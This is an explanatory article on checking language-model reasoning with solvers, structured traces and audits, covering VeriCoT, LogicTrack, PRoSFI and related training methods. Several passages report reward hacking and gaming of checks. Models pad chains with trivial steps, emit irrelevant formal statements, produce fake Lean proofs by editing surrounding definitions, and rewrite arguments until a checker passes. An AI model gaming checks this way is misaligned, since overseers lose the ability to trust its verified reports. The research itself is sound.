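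A less obvious problem with the same chain is that none of its formulas states the answer, that the mouse visits the rabbit. The chain's last steps are that the mouse is big, that big things visit the rabbit, and that the mouse therefore visits the rabbit. The translation turned these steps into a formula of the form "if A, and A implies B, then B". Such a formula is true in every situation, so it passes the check whatever the premises are, but it doesn't assert B. The revised chain includes the missing statement.

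The "contradiction" example is a medical question about whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In one step of the model's reasoning, these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. In another, they admit large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, which made the steps incompatible. The model's answer, "yes", was still correct. VeriCoT may have caused part of the contradiction itself, because the model's original conclusion mentioned only "various types of therapeutic molecules", and VeriCoT turned this into a claim about large ones when it split the text into steps.

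The revised chain passed, but its formulas still conflict with common sense. They state that a Cx43 hemichannel exists, that Cx43 channels admit all macromolecules, that hemichannels admit nothing over 1,000 daltons, and that every macromolecule weighs more than that. Together, they imply that there are no macromolecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because no formula states that any exist. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as entailed only if the premises can all be true together, but these formulas would pass that test too. Adding "at least one macromolecule exists" would expose the conflict.

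The "untranslatable" example comes from a tax question. The model remarked that there might be jurisdictional implications because the employer was American, and VeriCoT's logic couldn't express "might". The revised chain passed because the model deleted the remark. The answer didn't depend on the remark, but legal and medical arguments often need such qualifications, and chains that leave them out are more likely to pass this kind of check.

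A failed check can therefore result from a bad step or a bad translation. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by translating each step twice, once directly and once after a model has restated it more strictly. If the versions conflict, or if a harmless rewording makes the failure disappear, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation. On 240 chains that people had checked by hand, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for telling sound chains from faulty ones was 70.7 out of 100. SymDiag outperformed an LLM judge, and its score fell when the researchers removed either translation. But like semantic self-verification, it can miss a misreading that the model repeats in both versions.

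### How well a pass predicts a correct answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on artificial puzzles from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions on American tax law from SARA. Precision here depends only on the final answers, not on the steps. The last two columns are derived from other numbers in the paper. All values except the number of questions are percentages.

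| Dataset | Questions | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy, all chains | Accuracy, rejected chains | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 60.8 | 56.1 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 26.2 |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 16.5 |

On ProofWriter, chains that passed the check were more likely to have correct answers. About 181 chains passed, and about 33 more of them had correct answers than the model's general accuracy would predict.

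The 2.9-point margin on BioASQ could easily be chance, because it amounts to two or three answers among the roughly 86 chains that passed. Rejected chains were correct almost as often as accepted ones. The seven-point margin on SARA is also uncertain, at about four answers among 56 passing chains.

Subject matter probably explains part of the difference. In ProofWriter, the correct answer is defined as whatever follows from the stated rules, so a valid argument from those rules must reach it. The answer to a biomedical question depends on how cells actually work, so a valid argument from an overstated premise can lead to a wrong answer, and careless reasoning can still lead to a well-known fact, as in the connexin example.

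Most of VeriCoT's coverage depends on the premises it generates. Without premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, or about 13, 10 and 2 chains. Two rival methods had higher precision than VeriCoT on SARA, at 92.0% and 94.1%, but accepted only 6.8% and 4.8% of the chains.

### What the feedback changes

After one round of revision, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Answer accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA. The feedback mostly led the model to argue for its answers in a form that VeriCoT could verify rather than to find better ones.

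A pass after revision may also be weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Only failed chains went back to the model, so the accuracy of the newly accepted ones can be calculated from the change in the totals. On ProofWriter, about 78% of them had correct answers, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time. On BioASQ and SARA, the new passes were at least about as accurate as the original ones, but there were only around 30 of them on each. Including the judge's comments in the feedback made little difference on ProofWriter, where the pass rate was 60.6%, but raised the rate to 36.9% on BioASQ and lowered it to 23.0% on SARA.

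Revision also raised pass rates in the version that generates no premises, to 30.7% on ProofWriter, 29.7% on BioASQ and 16.1% on SARA. That version requires inferences to follow from earlier formulas but checks statements of fact only for consistency. The model may have made some chains pass by writing out more of their assumptions, which makes an argument more complete even if the assumptions are false.

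Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to train a model. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs a solver on each step while the model is still reasoning.

### Premises invented to make a step follow

Suppose that Charlie lives with his uncle, and the chain's conclusion is still that he qualifies. The document's rule doesn't support this, so VeriCoT prompts a language model for a premise that would. The model might generate "An uncle who lives with a child counts as a parent". Z3 then confirms that the conclusion follows with this premise added. The conclusion now depends on whether the benefit rules treat uncles as parents, which only a language model has evaluated.

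A solver can't prevent this, because any step that is consistent with the established formulas can be added as its own premise, and it then entails itself. In the first step about Charlie, the premise and the step are identical, which is legitimate because the question contains the statement. Z3 would return the same result if a model had made the statement up. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as a premise.

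VeriCoT therefore relies on its judge to reject bad premises. The judge found support in the source for 96.4% of the premises that VeriCoT attributed to the text on ProofWriter, but for only 87.3% on BioASQ. It accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises on SARA. A chain usually needs several premises, which raises the chance that at least one is bad. The failed connexin chain took four from its document. If each independently had an 87.3% chance of being sound, the chance that all four were sound would be only 58%.

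The judge can also misunderstand a problem in the same way as the model that wrote the chain, as in Natural Program. If a model made the same mistake on the problem about Melanie's pennies, VeriCoT would need the premise that a quarter is worth 25 pennies. A judge would have no reason to reject this true premise, so the chain could pass with an answer of 313 instead of 63. The model has misread "pennies" in the question, and neither the premise nor the inference shows this.

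Writing the premises out still helps, because a benefits officer who reads the list will notice the claim about uncles more easily than a gap in a fluent paragraph, and can look up the rule. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only that the formulas follow from the premises, not that the premises are true or the translations accurate.

### Reasoning that isn't on the page

Even if every premise is true and every step follows, the steps may not have produced the answer. A model that learned in training that connexin hemichannels can deliver drugs could answer from memory and write a valid argument afterwards. VeriCoT would accept that argument just as it would one the model had used to reach the answer.

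Revision makes this harder to rule out. In the mouse and connexin examples, the model already had its answer and changed the argument until the checker accepted it. Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps requires an experiment like Jia and Mu's.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model writes down only part of its reasoning, the premises VeriCoT generates may fill the gaps with an argument the model never used.

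## Checking steps during generation and rewarding those that pass

VeriCoT checks a chain of thought after the model has finished it, when later steps may already depend on a bad one. A system can instead check each step as the model writes it and make the model backtrack if the step fails. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the model to write steps that pass. Both approaches usually increase the share of steps that a solver accepts, but they don't always improve the answers. Training on verdicts can teach a model to satisfy a weak checker without reasoning any better.

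### How LogicTrack scores a step

The system in *LogicTrack* makes the model write each step in three parts. The context lists the premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses. The explanation supplies unstated background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and the conclusion is the new claim. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the context and explanation entail the conclusion. The step then gets a score:

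score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the context comes from the problem's premises, a language model accepts the explanation, and the resulting formulas can all be true together, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if its negation follows or GPT-4o-mini can't produce a well-formed translation. If the solver can prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, verification is a constant α between 0 and 1, because a sound step may be too hard for the solver.

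The paper gives no values for λ and α, so suppose both are 0.5. One step concludes that Bob is Charlie's parent from the premise that Bob is Charlie's father and the explanation that a father is a parent. It scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Another step has acceptable premises, but the solver can't decide whether its conclusion follows, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is below the pass mark of 0.8, so the model has to rewrite the step. If α were 0.6, the step would score exactly 0.8 and pass.

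When a step fails, the model receives a short description of the error and continues from the last accepted step. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the candidate with the highest score and moves on, so a finished chain can still contain failed steps. The average score so far must also be at least 0.5. This requirement matters only after the system has kept a failed step, since all other accepted steps score at least 0.8.

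### Fewer unverified steps, uneven accuracy

The tests covered seven models and eight datasets, with three measures: accuracy, the share of unverified steps, and a version of accuracy that weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that passed. LogicTrack beat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning in 133 of 168 comparisons. The last two measures, which depend on the solver, improved in 104 of 112 comparisons. Accuracy rose in only 29 of 56, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9.

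Some of the individual results, in per cent, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model and dataset | Unverified steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5 → 23.8 | 54.3 → 79.9 |
| Gemini-2.5, FOLIO | 75.6 → 27.8 | 79.3 → 77.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3 → 16.1 | 61.9 → 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASC | 44.7 → 16.3 | 84.9 → 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5, SARA | 55.0 → 68.4 | 77.9 → 77.2 |

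Gemini's drop on FOLIO is about two questions. GPT-4o-mini's drop on LogiQA, a set of exam questions about short passages, is about 13 questions out of 176. Five of the other six models improved on LogiQA, so the dataset alone doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's drop.

The solver-based measures favour the method, because the same tools, GPT-4o-mini and Z3, guided the rewriting and scored the result. If GPT-4o-mini mistranslates a rewritten step in a way that lets it pass, the step counts as an improvement.

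An experiment on SARA's tax questions separated the effects of the score's two parts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% without any checks. With the fidelity test alone, accuracy rose to 64.0%, but the share of unverified steps also rose, from 39.1% to 48.8%. Adding the solver cut that share to 9.9% but left accuracy at 63.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, the fidelity test alone raised accuracy by 10.7 points, and the solver added another 2.2. Most of the accuracy gain could therefore come from a language model's review of the premises, or just from the chance to try again, which the experiment didn't test separately.

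### Why outcome rewards tolerate bad steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final answer and sometimes on the format. It applies to the whole response, so when a response contains a bad step but reaches the right answer, training reinforces the bad step too. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that takes a rule giving managers access and infers that Alex, who isn't a manager, lacks access. The inference is invalid because the rule doesn't exclude everyone else, but the response earns full reward if its conclusion matches the answer key.

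Faulty steps seem to be common, even in chains of thought that reach correct answers. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked chains of thought with formal tools. The tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers and 52.4% of the steps in chains with wrong ones. Some of the disproved steps may have been sound but badly translated into formal notation.

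Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, measured how rewarding a model for correct final answers affects its reasoning steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on ProverQA, a set of artificial logic problems. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%.

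### PRoSFI's structured steps

Their alternative, PRoSFI, also rewards the steps. The model first reasons in prose and then summarises its argument as a list of small formal steps. One problem asks whether it is true that Hattie does not gain her community's respect. Its premises include h1 (if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect), h3 (Hattie has moral courage) and h4 (everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles). In simplified notation, the summary looks like this:

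```
{"id": "s1", "dependencies": ["h3", "h4"],
 "rule": "modus ponens",
 "conclusion": "stands_up(Hattie)"}
{"id": "answer_false", "dependencies": ["h1", "s1"],
 "rule": "modus ponens",
 "conclusion": "not (not respected(Hattie))"}
```

The model must base each conclusion on fewer than five lines and state which ones, but it doesn't have to write a proof. A solver such as Z3, or one of Lean's automatic proof procedures, tries to prove each conclusion from those lines. The reward is 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but a step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

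The training algorithm compares responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result, or advantage, makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that the model writes four responses, all in the right format:

| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | PRoSFI reward | Advantage |
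|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all steps pass | 1.0 | +0.58 | 1.0 | +1.68 |
| Correct, one step fails | 1.0 | +0.58 | 0.3 | −0.37 |
| Correct, two steps fail | 1.0 | +0.58 | 0.3 | −0.37 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.73 | 0.1 | −0.95 |

Training with the outcome reward reinforces all three correct responses equally, while training with PRoSFI reinforces only the verified one. But if none of the correct responses passed, their rewards would all be 0.3 and their advantages would be +0.58, as with the outcome reward. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes writes a chain that passes.

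This helps to explain why asking for complete Lean proofs failed when Chen and colleagues tried it with the same reward scheme. The 7B model rarely wrote code that compiled, and even after training, only 13.8% of its responses to the hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that did compile were often a single automatic command that had little to do with the model's prose.

The table shows results, in per cent, for the three kinds of training on the hard problems and on an extra set of even harder ones. A response counts as sound if its answer is correct and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model, finds no error in its reasoning.

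| Training | Hard, accuracy | Hard, sound | Extra, accuracy | Extra, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

PRoSFI made the reasoning much sounder without reducing accuracy. It produced a similar gain on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in training, soundness was 80.9% with PRoSFI and 47.9% with the outcome reward.

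The judge was separate from the prover that gave the rewards, so these gains don't come only from learning to pass that prover. But when the researchers read ten responses from each method, they found invalid deductions in five of PRoSFI's and eight of those from outcome training. Errors can survive partly because the prover checks only the summary, which may leave out a faulty part of the prose. The problems also came with their premises already in formal notation, so the experiments avoided the translation errors that cause most of LINC's failures.

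### SymStep, interleaved checks and VeriLogic

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a checker to guide a model without training or reward. The model solves grid puzzles by making one claim at a time, such as "Alice has the cat." A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. It rejects claims that contradict the table, removes the cat from everyone else's options if it accepts the claim about Alice, and fills in any cell with only one option left. One version also gives hints that point the model to the open cell with the fewest options.

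On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, Claude Haiku solved 28 with checks, 34 with checks and hints, and none with prose reasoning. The score of zero is suspicious, because some of the puzzles had only two houses and the researchers' software had failed to read prose answers from another model, Sonnet. In a smaller test of six puzzles with three runs each, Haiku solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72% with checks alone. It rarely contradicted itself but often got stuck without hints. The program checks only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones, so it can accept a guess that no clue supports.

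Cao and colleagues trained models to alternate between prose, code for a solver or calculator, and the output of that code. The models first learned to imitate about 14,000 examples, then were trained with reinforcement learning. A well-formed response earned up to 4 points if its answer was correct and lost at least 2 if it was wrong, with deductions for faults such as too many tool calls. The solver's results didn't affect the reward, so a disproved step was not penalized if the answer was right.

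The 7B model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% after training on the same data in prose. The difference includes the benefit of running calculations in Python, so it doesn't measure the value of logical checks alone. SimpleTIR, another model that uses Python, averaged 49.4%.

In an early version, the model had to end each step with a verdict such as "proved" or "disproved", and this requirement made it worse at maths. It would ask the solver to confirm a sum instead of doing the calculation itself. One problem asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10), but the model wrote a complicated, irrelevant formula, received the verdict "disproved", explained it away and answered 81, which isn't a cube. Making the checks optional improved the maths scores.

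In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a method that counts proofs towards the reward, using three models. For each problem, the model writes separate arguments that the statement is true, false and unknown, and can support the first two with Lean proofs. The whole response earns a reward for its answer and format. Each argument also earns its own reward, which affects only the text of that argument, for a correct verdict, consistency with the final answer and, where applicable, an accepted proof.

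VeriLogic beat the strongest rival on each model by 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points on average, but the proof rewards account for little of this. The researchers added the parts one by one for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Problems in prose | 80.7 |
| Problems already translated into Lean | 90.0 |
| Translation and training with random rewards | 91.9 |
| Translation and training with the outcome reward | 92.7 |
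| Translation and training with separate rewards for each argument | 93.7 |
| Full system, which also repairs failed proofs | 96.5 |

The largest gain came from supplying the translation, before any training. Random rewards did almost as well as rewards for correct answers, and the separate rewards added about one point. The test problems were also easier than usual for a system of this kind, because the researchers kept only those they could translate into Lean and, for true and false statements, prove.

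### Fine-tuning on chains that passed

A simpler way to use the verdicts is to select good examples for a model to imitate. LogicTrack fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 chains with correct answers and verified steps. Many of the examples also included a failed step, a special token that means "go back", and the corrected continuation. The fine-tuned models then worked without a solver. The table shows their averages across the eight datasets, weighted by number of questions, in per cent.

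| Model | Accuracy | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 → 68.1 | 41.7 → 44.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6 → 63.1 | 37.9 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 → 71.2 | 47.4 → 46.7 |

All three models answered more questions correctly, but the share of unverified steps rose for Llama and Mistral and fell by less than a point for Qwen. The models may have learned the datasets' style and answer labels more than valid reasoning. On SARA, the only dataset not used in training, accuracy rose by 10.3 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen but fell by 8.1 for Mistral.

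Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,200 chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared randomly chosen chains with chains that had passed both VeriCoT and its judge. On ProofWriter, the verified chains led to higher accuracy (51.1% against 47.3%) but a slightly lower pass rate (23.2% against 24.6%). On BioASQ, they led to higher accuracy (79.7% against 78.5%) and the same pass rate (22.9%).

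The team had to train the model on failures as well to raise the pass rate. They applied direct preference optimisation to about 900 pairs of chains, each pairing a passing chain with a failing one. The pass rate rose to 27.8% on ProofWriter and 26.8% on BioASQ, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both.

They also ran four steps of reinforcement learning, with and without VeriCoT's verdict in the reward. Including the verdict raised the pass rate by about two points on each dataset and accuracy by one point or slightly more. But precision fell from 86.5% to 84.2% on ProofWriter and from 79.3% to 77.3% on BioASQ. Precision would fall like this if the model were learning to pass without reasoning better. However, the drop amounts to only two or three answers on each dataset, and four training steps are too few for a firm conclusion.

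### Trivial steps and padding

An entailment test doesn't show whether a valid step contributes anything. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore defines a tautological step as one that follows from the general constraints of the domain, without the problem's premises. A novel step is valid, isn't tautological, doesn't follow from the steps already accepted and doesn't restate a premise. In the problem about Hattie, a solver would accept the tautological step "Hattie has moral courage or she doesn't", the restated premise "Hattie has moral courage" and the novel step "Hattie stands up for her principles".

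Whether a model benefits from adding trivial steps depends on the reward. PRoSFI gives short and long verified chains the same reward, so padding a verified chain does not change its reward. A reward based on the share of verified steps would encourage padding. If three of a chain's four steps pass, the share is 75%. Adding six trivial steps that pass raises it to 90% without fixing the failed step.

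*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this kind of gaming. The researchers used policies written as code, so that an exact checker could determine whether each reason a model cited affected the outcome. They trained a 4B model with weaker checkers while the exact one scored every response. One weak checker tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient, a test a model can still pass after adding irrelevant reasons. In every repeated run, the model trained with this checker got a lower score from the exact checker than a model trained with the exact checker did, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A second weak checker did more damage. The model also padded its responses on other data, where the problem didn't show in its overall score.

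Models have found similar shortcuts in other formal tasks. *FormaRL* (2025) trained a model to translate mathematics into formal statements, using one reward check for syntax and another for agreement with the original. Without the second check, the model soon wrote the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a programming task whose formal specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number could pass. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for empty ones, because an empty specification that passes could otherwise receive a higher reward than a useful one that fails.

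A checker can also leave part of its input unprotected. The training system in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) checked a Lean proof's syntax and whether the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit the definitions and other text around the theorem, and it learned to produce fake proofs that passed. After the developers repaired the checks and resumed training from an earlier point, the share of valid proofs rose.

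### Convenient premises

PRoSFI prevents invented premises like those that VeriCoT can accept, because each step may use only the given premises and earlier steps. LogicTrack is more vulnerable to them, since the model writes the explanation itself. Its instructions forbid using explanations to fill gaps in the logic, but the judge that reviews them is told to be lenient and to flag only direct conflicts with the premises. An explanation such as "An uncle who lives with a child counts as a parent" could therefore pass, because it doesn't conflict with a rule about parents.

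Premises can also be harmless but unnecessary. VeriCoT's judge rated only 77% to 81% of the generated common-sense premises as necessary for the steps they supported.

One printed response from a model fine-tuned on LogicTrack's chains is more encouraging. Asked whether an imaginary creature called Sally is bitter, the model first deduced that Sally is not opaque. A solver would have accepted this step because it was valid, but it was irrelevant, and the model went back and followed the rules that led to the answer. However, the response ended with a step that only repeated an earlier conclusion.

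## Partly structured reasoning traces that can be audited

A solver can check a step only if a model can write it as a formula. Many useful steps can't be written that way, such as deciding from a doctor's notes whether a patient was confused. Semi-structured traces are a compromise in which each step has a name from a fixed vocabulary, stated inputs and a stated output, but the content may be free text and the step doesn't have to be executable. Software can still count the steps, match their inputs to earlier outputs and recompute the arithmetic. Researchers call these checks audits.

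### Program Trace Prompting

In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) obtained partly structured traces by prompting alone. For each task, they wrote a small Python program that reproduced the reasoning in three worked prose examples, and only those three. For instance, a function that named an athlete's sport could look it up in a short list. Running the program printed a record of every function call. The prompt contained these records and a description of each function, but none of the code. The model then had to predict the record such a program would print for a new question, although no program existed that could answer it.

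One task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. If the sentence says that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown, the main part of a correct trace, in simplified form, is:

```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')                        returned 'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown')                   returned 'American football'
consistent_sports('soccer', 'American football')  returned False
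```

The format had little effect on the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet model, which averaged 86.4% with traces and 85.5% with ordinary prose on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Accuracy with traces was significantly higher on three tasks and significantly lower on two. Over 99% of the function calls were well formed, and none used an invented function name. Many smaller models did less well with the format, and the accuracy of one fell from 43.8% to 31.0% on a subset of six tasks.

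Named steps also make mistakes easier to locate. Cohen and Cohen read a sample of traces with wrong answers and found a step with a wrong output in 78% of them. For example, `sport_for` might return "rugby" for Cazorla. In the other 22%, they found no clearly wrong output, but the steps didn't fit together. For example, the comparison might receive "rugby" after an earlier step returned "soccer". Software can catch such copying errors by comparing the two strings.

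### Steps that use more than their stated inputs

A Python function can use only the values it receives, but a language model can draw on all the text so far. Cohen and Cohen showed the difference by removing the first of the two sports that `consistent_sports` is meant to compare. Accuracy on the task went from 97.4% to 98.4%. The model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in the trace.

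They then ran the altered step in a separate prompt that gave the model only the stated input, and put the result back into the trace. This result matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but accuracy stayed at 97.4% because the model often added a second comparison and got that one right.

Such steps seem uncommon. When the researchers ran 25 unaltered steps from 12 language tasks in isolation, they found a significant change in the rest of the trace for only three. But an audit that compares stated inputs and outputs relies on the model having used those inputs, and auditors can't confirm that from the trace alone.

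### Semi-structured reasoning models

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025), Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on example traces, which taught it to write in the format without demonstrations in the prompt. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning and called the result a semi-structured reasoning model. To isolate the effect of the format, they trained a second model in the same way to reason in prose.

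| Test | Semi-structured (%) | Prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations with a formula | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Medical calculations with rules | 43.2 | 38.4 |
| Average over all benchmarks | 59.9 | 59.1 |

The medical questions come from MedCalc-Bench, which combines patient notes with 55 calculators that doctors use. Some calculators apply a formula, such as the one for body mass index, and others add up points according to rules.

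The semi-structured format helped on medical calculator problems but hurt on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where the semi-structured model scored lower than the prose model. This may be because every use of a medical calculator follows much the same procedure, which suits a fixed vocabulary of steps, whereas physics and biology questions have no common procedure. Overall, the two models scored about the same.

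The lead on medical formulas also matters less than it seems. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added each calculator's specification to the prompt, which raised the accuracy of the mid-range model GLM-4.6V from 51.9% to 81.5% without any training. With the same help, GPT-5.2 would reach an estimated 95% to 97%. Much of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from having to remember formulas, which a developer can supply. The stronger reason to use semi-structured traces is that software can audit them.

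### An audit for a missing rule

The CURB-65 score grades the severity of pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, at least 30 breaths a minute, low blood pressure (under 90 for the upper figure, or 60 or less for the lower), and an age of 65 or over. Suppose that a note describes a confused 72-year-old with high urea, 26 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 118/58. The correct score is 4. A model might write this trace, which is invented and slightly shortened:

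```
list_rules('CURB-65')
  returned ['confusion', 'urea', 'breathing', 'blood pressure', 'age']
check_rule('confusion', 'disoriented since morning')  returned 1
check_rule('urea', '24 mg/dL')                        returned 1
check_rule('breathing', '26 per minute')              returned 0
check_rule('age', '72')                               returned 1
add_points([1, 1, 0, 1])                              returned 3
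```

Each line is correct, and so is the sum. But the trace never evaluates the blood pressure rule, so the score is one point too low. A one-line test finds the omission:

```
count('check_rule') == len(output('list_rules'))
```

The left side is 4 and the right side is 5, so the trace fails. To run the same test on a prose solution, software would first have to work out which sentences evaluate a rule. Even with a structured trace, the test would pass if `list_rules` had also left out blood pressure. To catch that omission, somebody would have to supply the official list of rules for each calculator.

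Leng and colleagues call hand-written tests of this kind structured audits. On the rule calculations, 21% of the traces that failed the "one evaluation per rule" audit had the right answer, compared with 47% of those that passed. A failure is a useful warning, but more than half of the traces that passed still had wrong answers. If these figures cover the same traces as the 43.2% overall accuracy, about 15% of the traces failed the audit, and about four in five of the wrong answers passed it.

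### Typicality audits

Structured audits can find only the faults their designers thought of. A typicality audit instead learns which patterns of steps are common in earlier traces and flags traces with an improbable pattern.

The simplest kind of pattern is the sequence of step names without the inputs and outputs. For CURB-65, this would be one `list_rules` step, followed by five `check_rule` steps and then one `add_points` step. If 95 of 100 earlier traces had this pattern, a trace with only four checks would stand out, even if nobody had written a test for missing rules.

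However, a common pattern can be wrong. If most of the earlier traces skipped blood pressure, the audit would accept the omission and flag the complete trace. It can also flag a sound but unusual method. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows a similar weakness in scoring solutions by the milestones they reach. One correct derivation bypassed two of the expected milestones by a valid route and scored only 1/3.

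Some tasks also have no typical pattern to learn. In Cohen and Cohen's tests, every trace for counting objects used the same sequence of steps, but the traces for sorting words varied widely. Mistakes in how the steps fitted together were concentrated in tasks with varied sequences, so a typicality audit may have the least information to use where such mistakes are most common.

### Faulty arithmetic and correct answers

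Leng and colleagues audited the traces for the formula calculations by recomputing the arithmetic in each one. Forty-nine percent of the traces failed, but they were just as accurate as the ones that passed.

This is partly because the audit requires exact arithmetic, while the benchmark accepts any answer within 5% of the key. For a patient who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall, a trace that rounds the square of 1.75 from 3.0625 to 3.06 gives a body mass index of 26.14 instead of 26.12. The audit rejects the trace for this harmless rounding error, but the benchmark counts the answer as correct.

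The model may also have reached some answers without using the calculation it wrote down. In PAL, an interpreter passes each value to the next line, so a wrong value carries through to the answer. In a semi-structured trace, the model writes every value itself and can write a correct answer after a wrong intermediate result. The audit doesn't distinguish such a case from harmless rounding. Either way, a correct answer is no evidence that the written arithmetic was exact, and the audit doesn't help a user predict which answers the benchmark will accept.

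Prose solutions to the same kind of problem also contain many hidden faults. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had a language model separately grade the choice of formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 62.7% to 43.6% when all four had to be correct. Their stricter limits on rounding probably account for some of the drop.

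### Changing the trace to see if the answer changes

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a model's answer depends on its structured trace. It uses four tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate structure. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a set number of points. The researchers changed some of the marks, gave the model the edited list and checked whether the model's total changed accordingly.

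The result depended on whether the model could reach the answer another way. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 models, gave a total that matched its own marks in 83% of cases and the edited marks equally often. In another task, it traced the values of variables through a short program and then predicted the output. Its prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without using the trace.

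Most models followed false changes more readily than corrections. This suggests that they didn't ignore edits because they recognised mistakes, which would have been a sensible reason to ignore a false value. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had gone wrong, probably on harder questions.

Training had mixed effects. Somov and colleagues used preference optimisation to teach Qwen3-8B to follow the edited structures. On a fact-checking task, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases in which its verdict agreed with the checklist both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%. Requiring the model to pass the structure to a tool worked much better and nearly closed the gap in most cases, because the tool computed the answer from the structure.

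None of these models was a semi-structured reasoning model, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning. Still, adding up medical points resembles the chemistry task, where the larger models mostly followed the edits. This fits the audit results for medical calculations, where wrong answers were associated with a missing rule but not with inexact arithmetic.

### How VeryTrace divides the checks

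Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, designed a notation that is meant to work for any subject. The model first reasons in prose, and the system then processes the result in four stages:

1. A language model reads only the question and lists the initial facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It doesn't have the reasoning, so it can't leave out a constraint to make a faulty solution look valid.
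2. A language model translates the reasoning into steps of four types: ASSUME, COMPUTE, DEDUCE and CONCLUDE. Each step lists the facts and earlier steps that it depends on.
3. Software and an LLM judge check the translated trace.
4. If a check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and revises its reasoning. The system allows up to five rounds.

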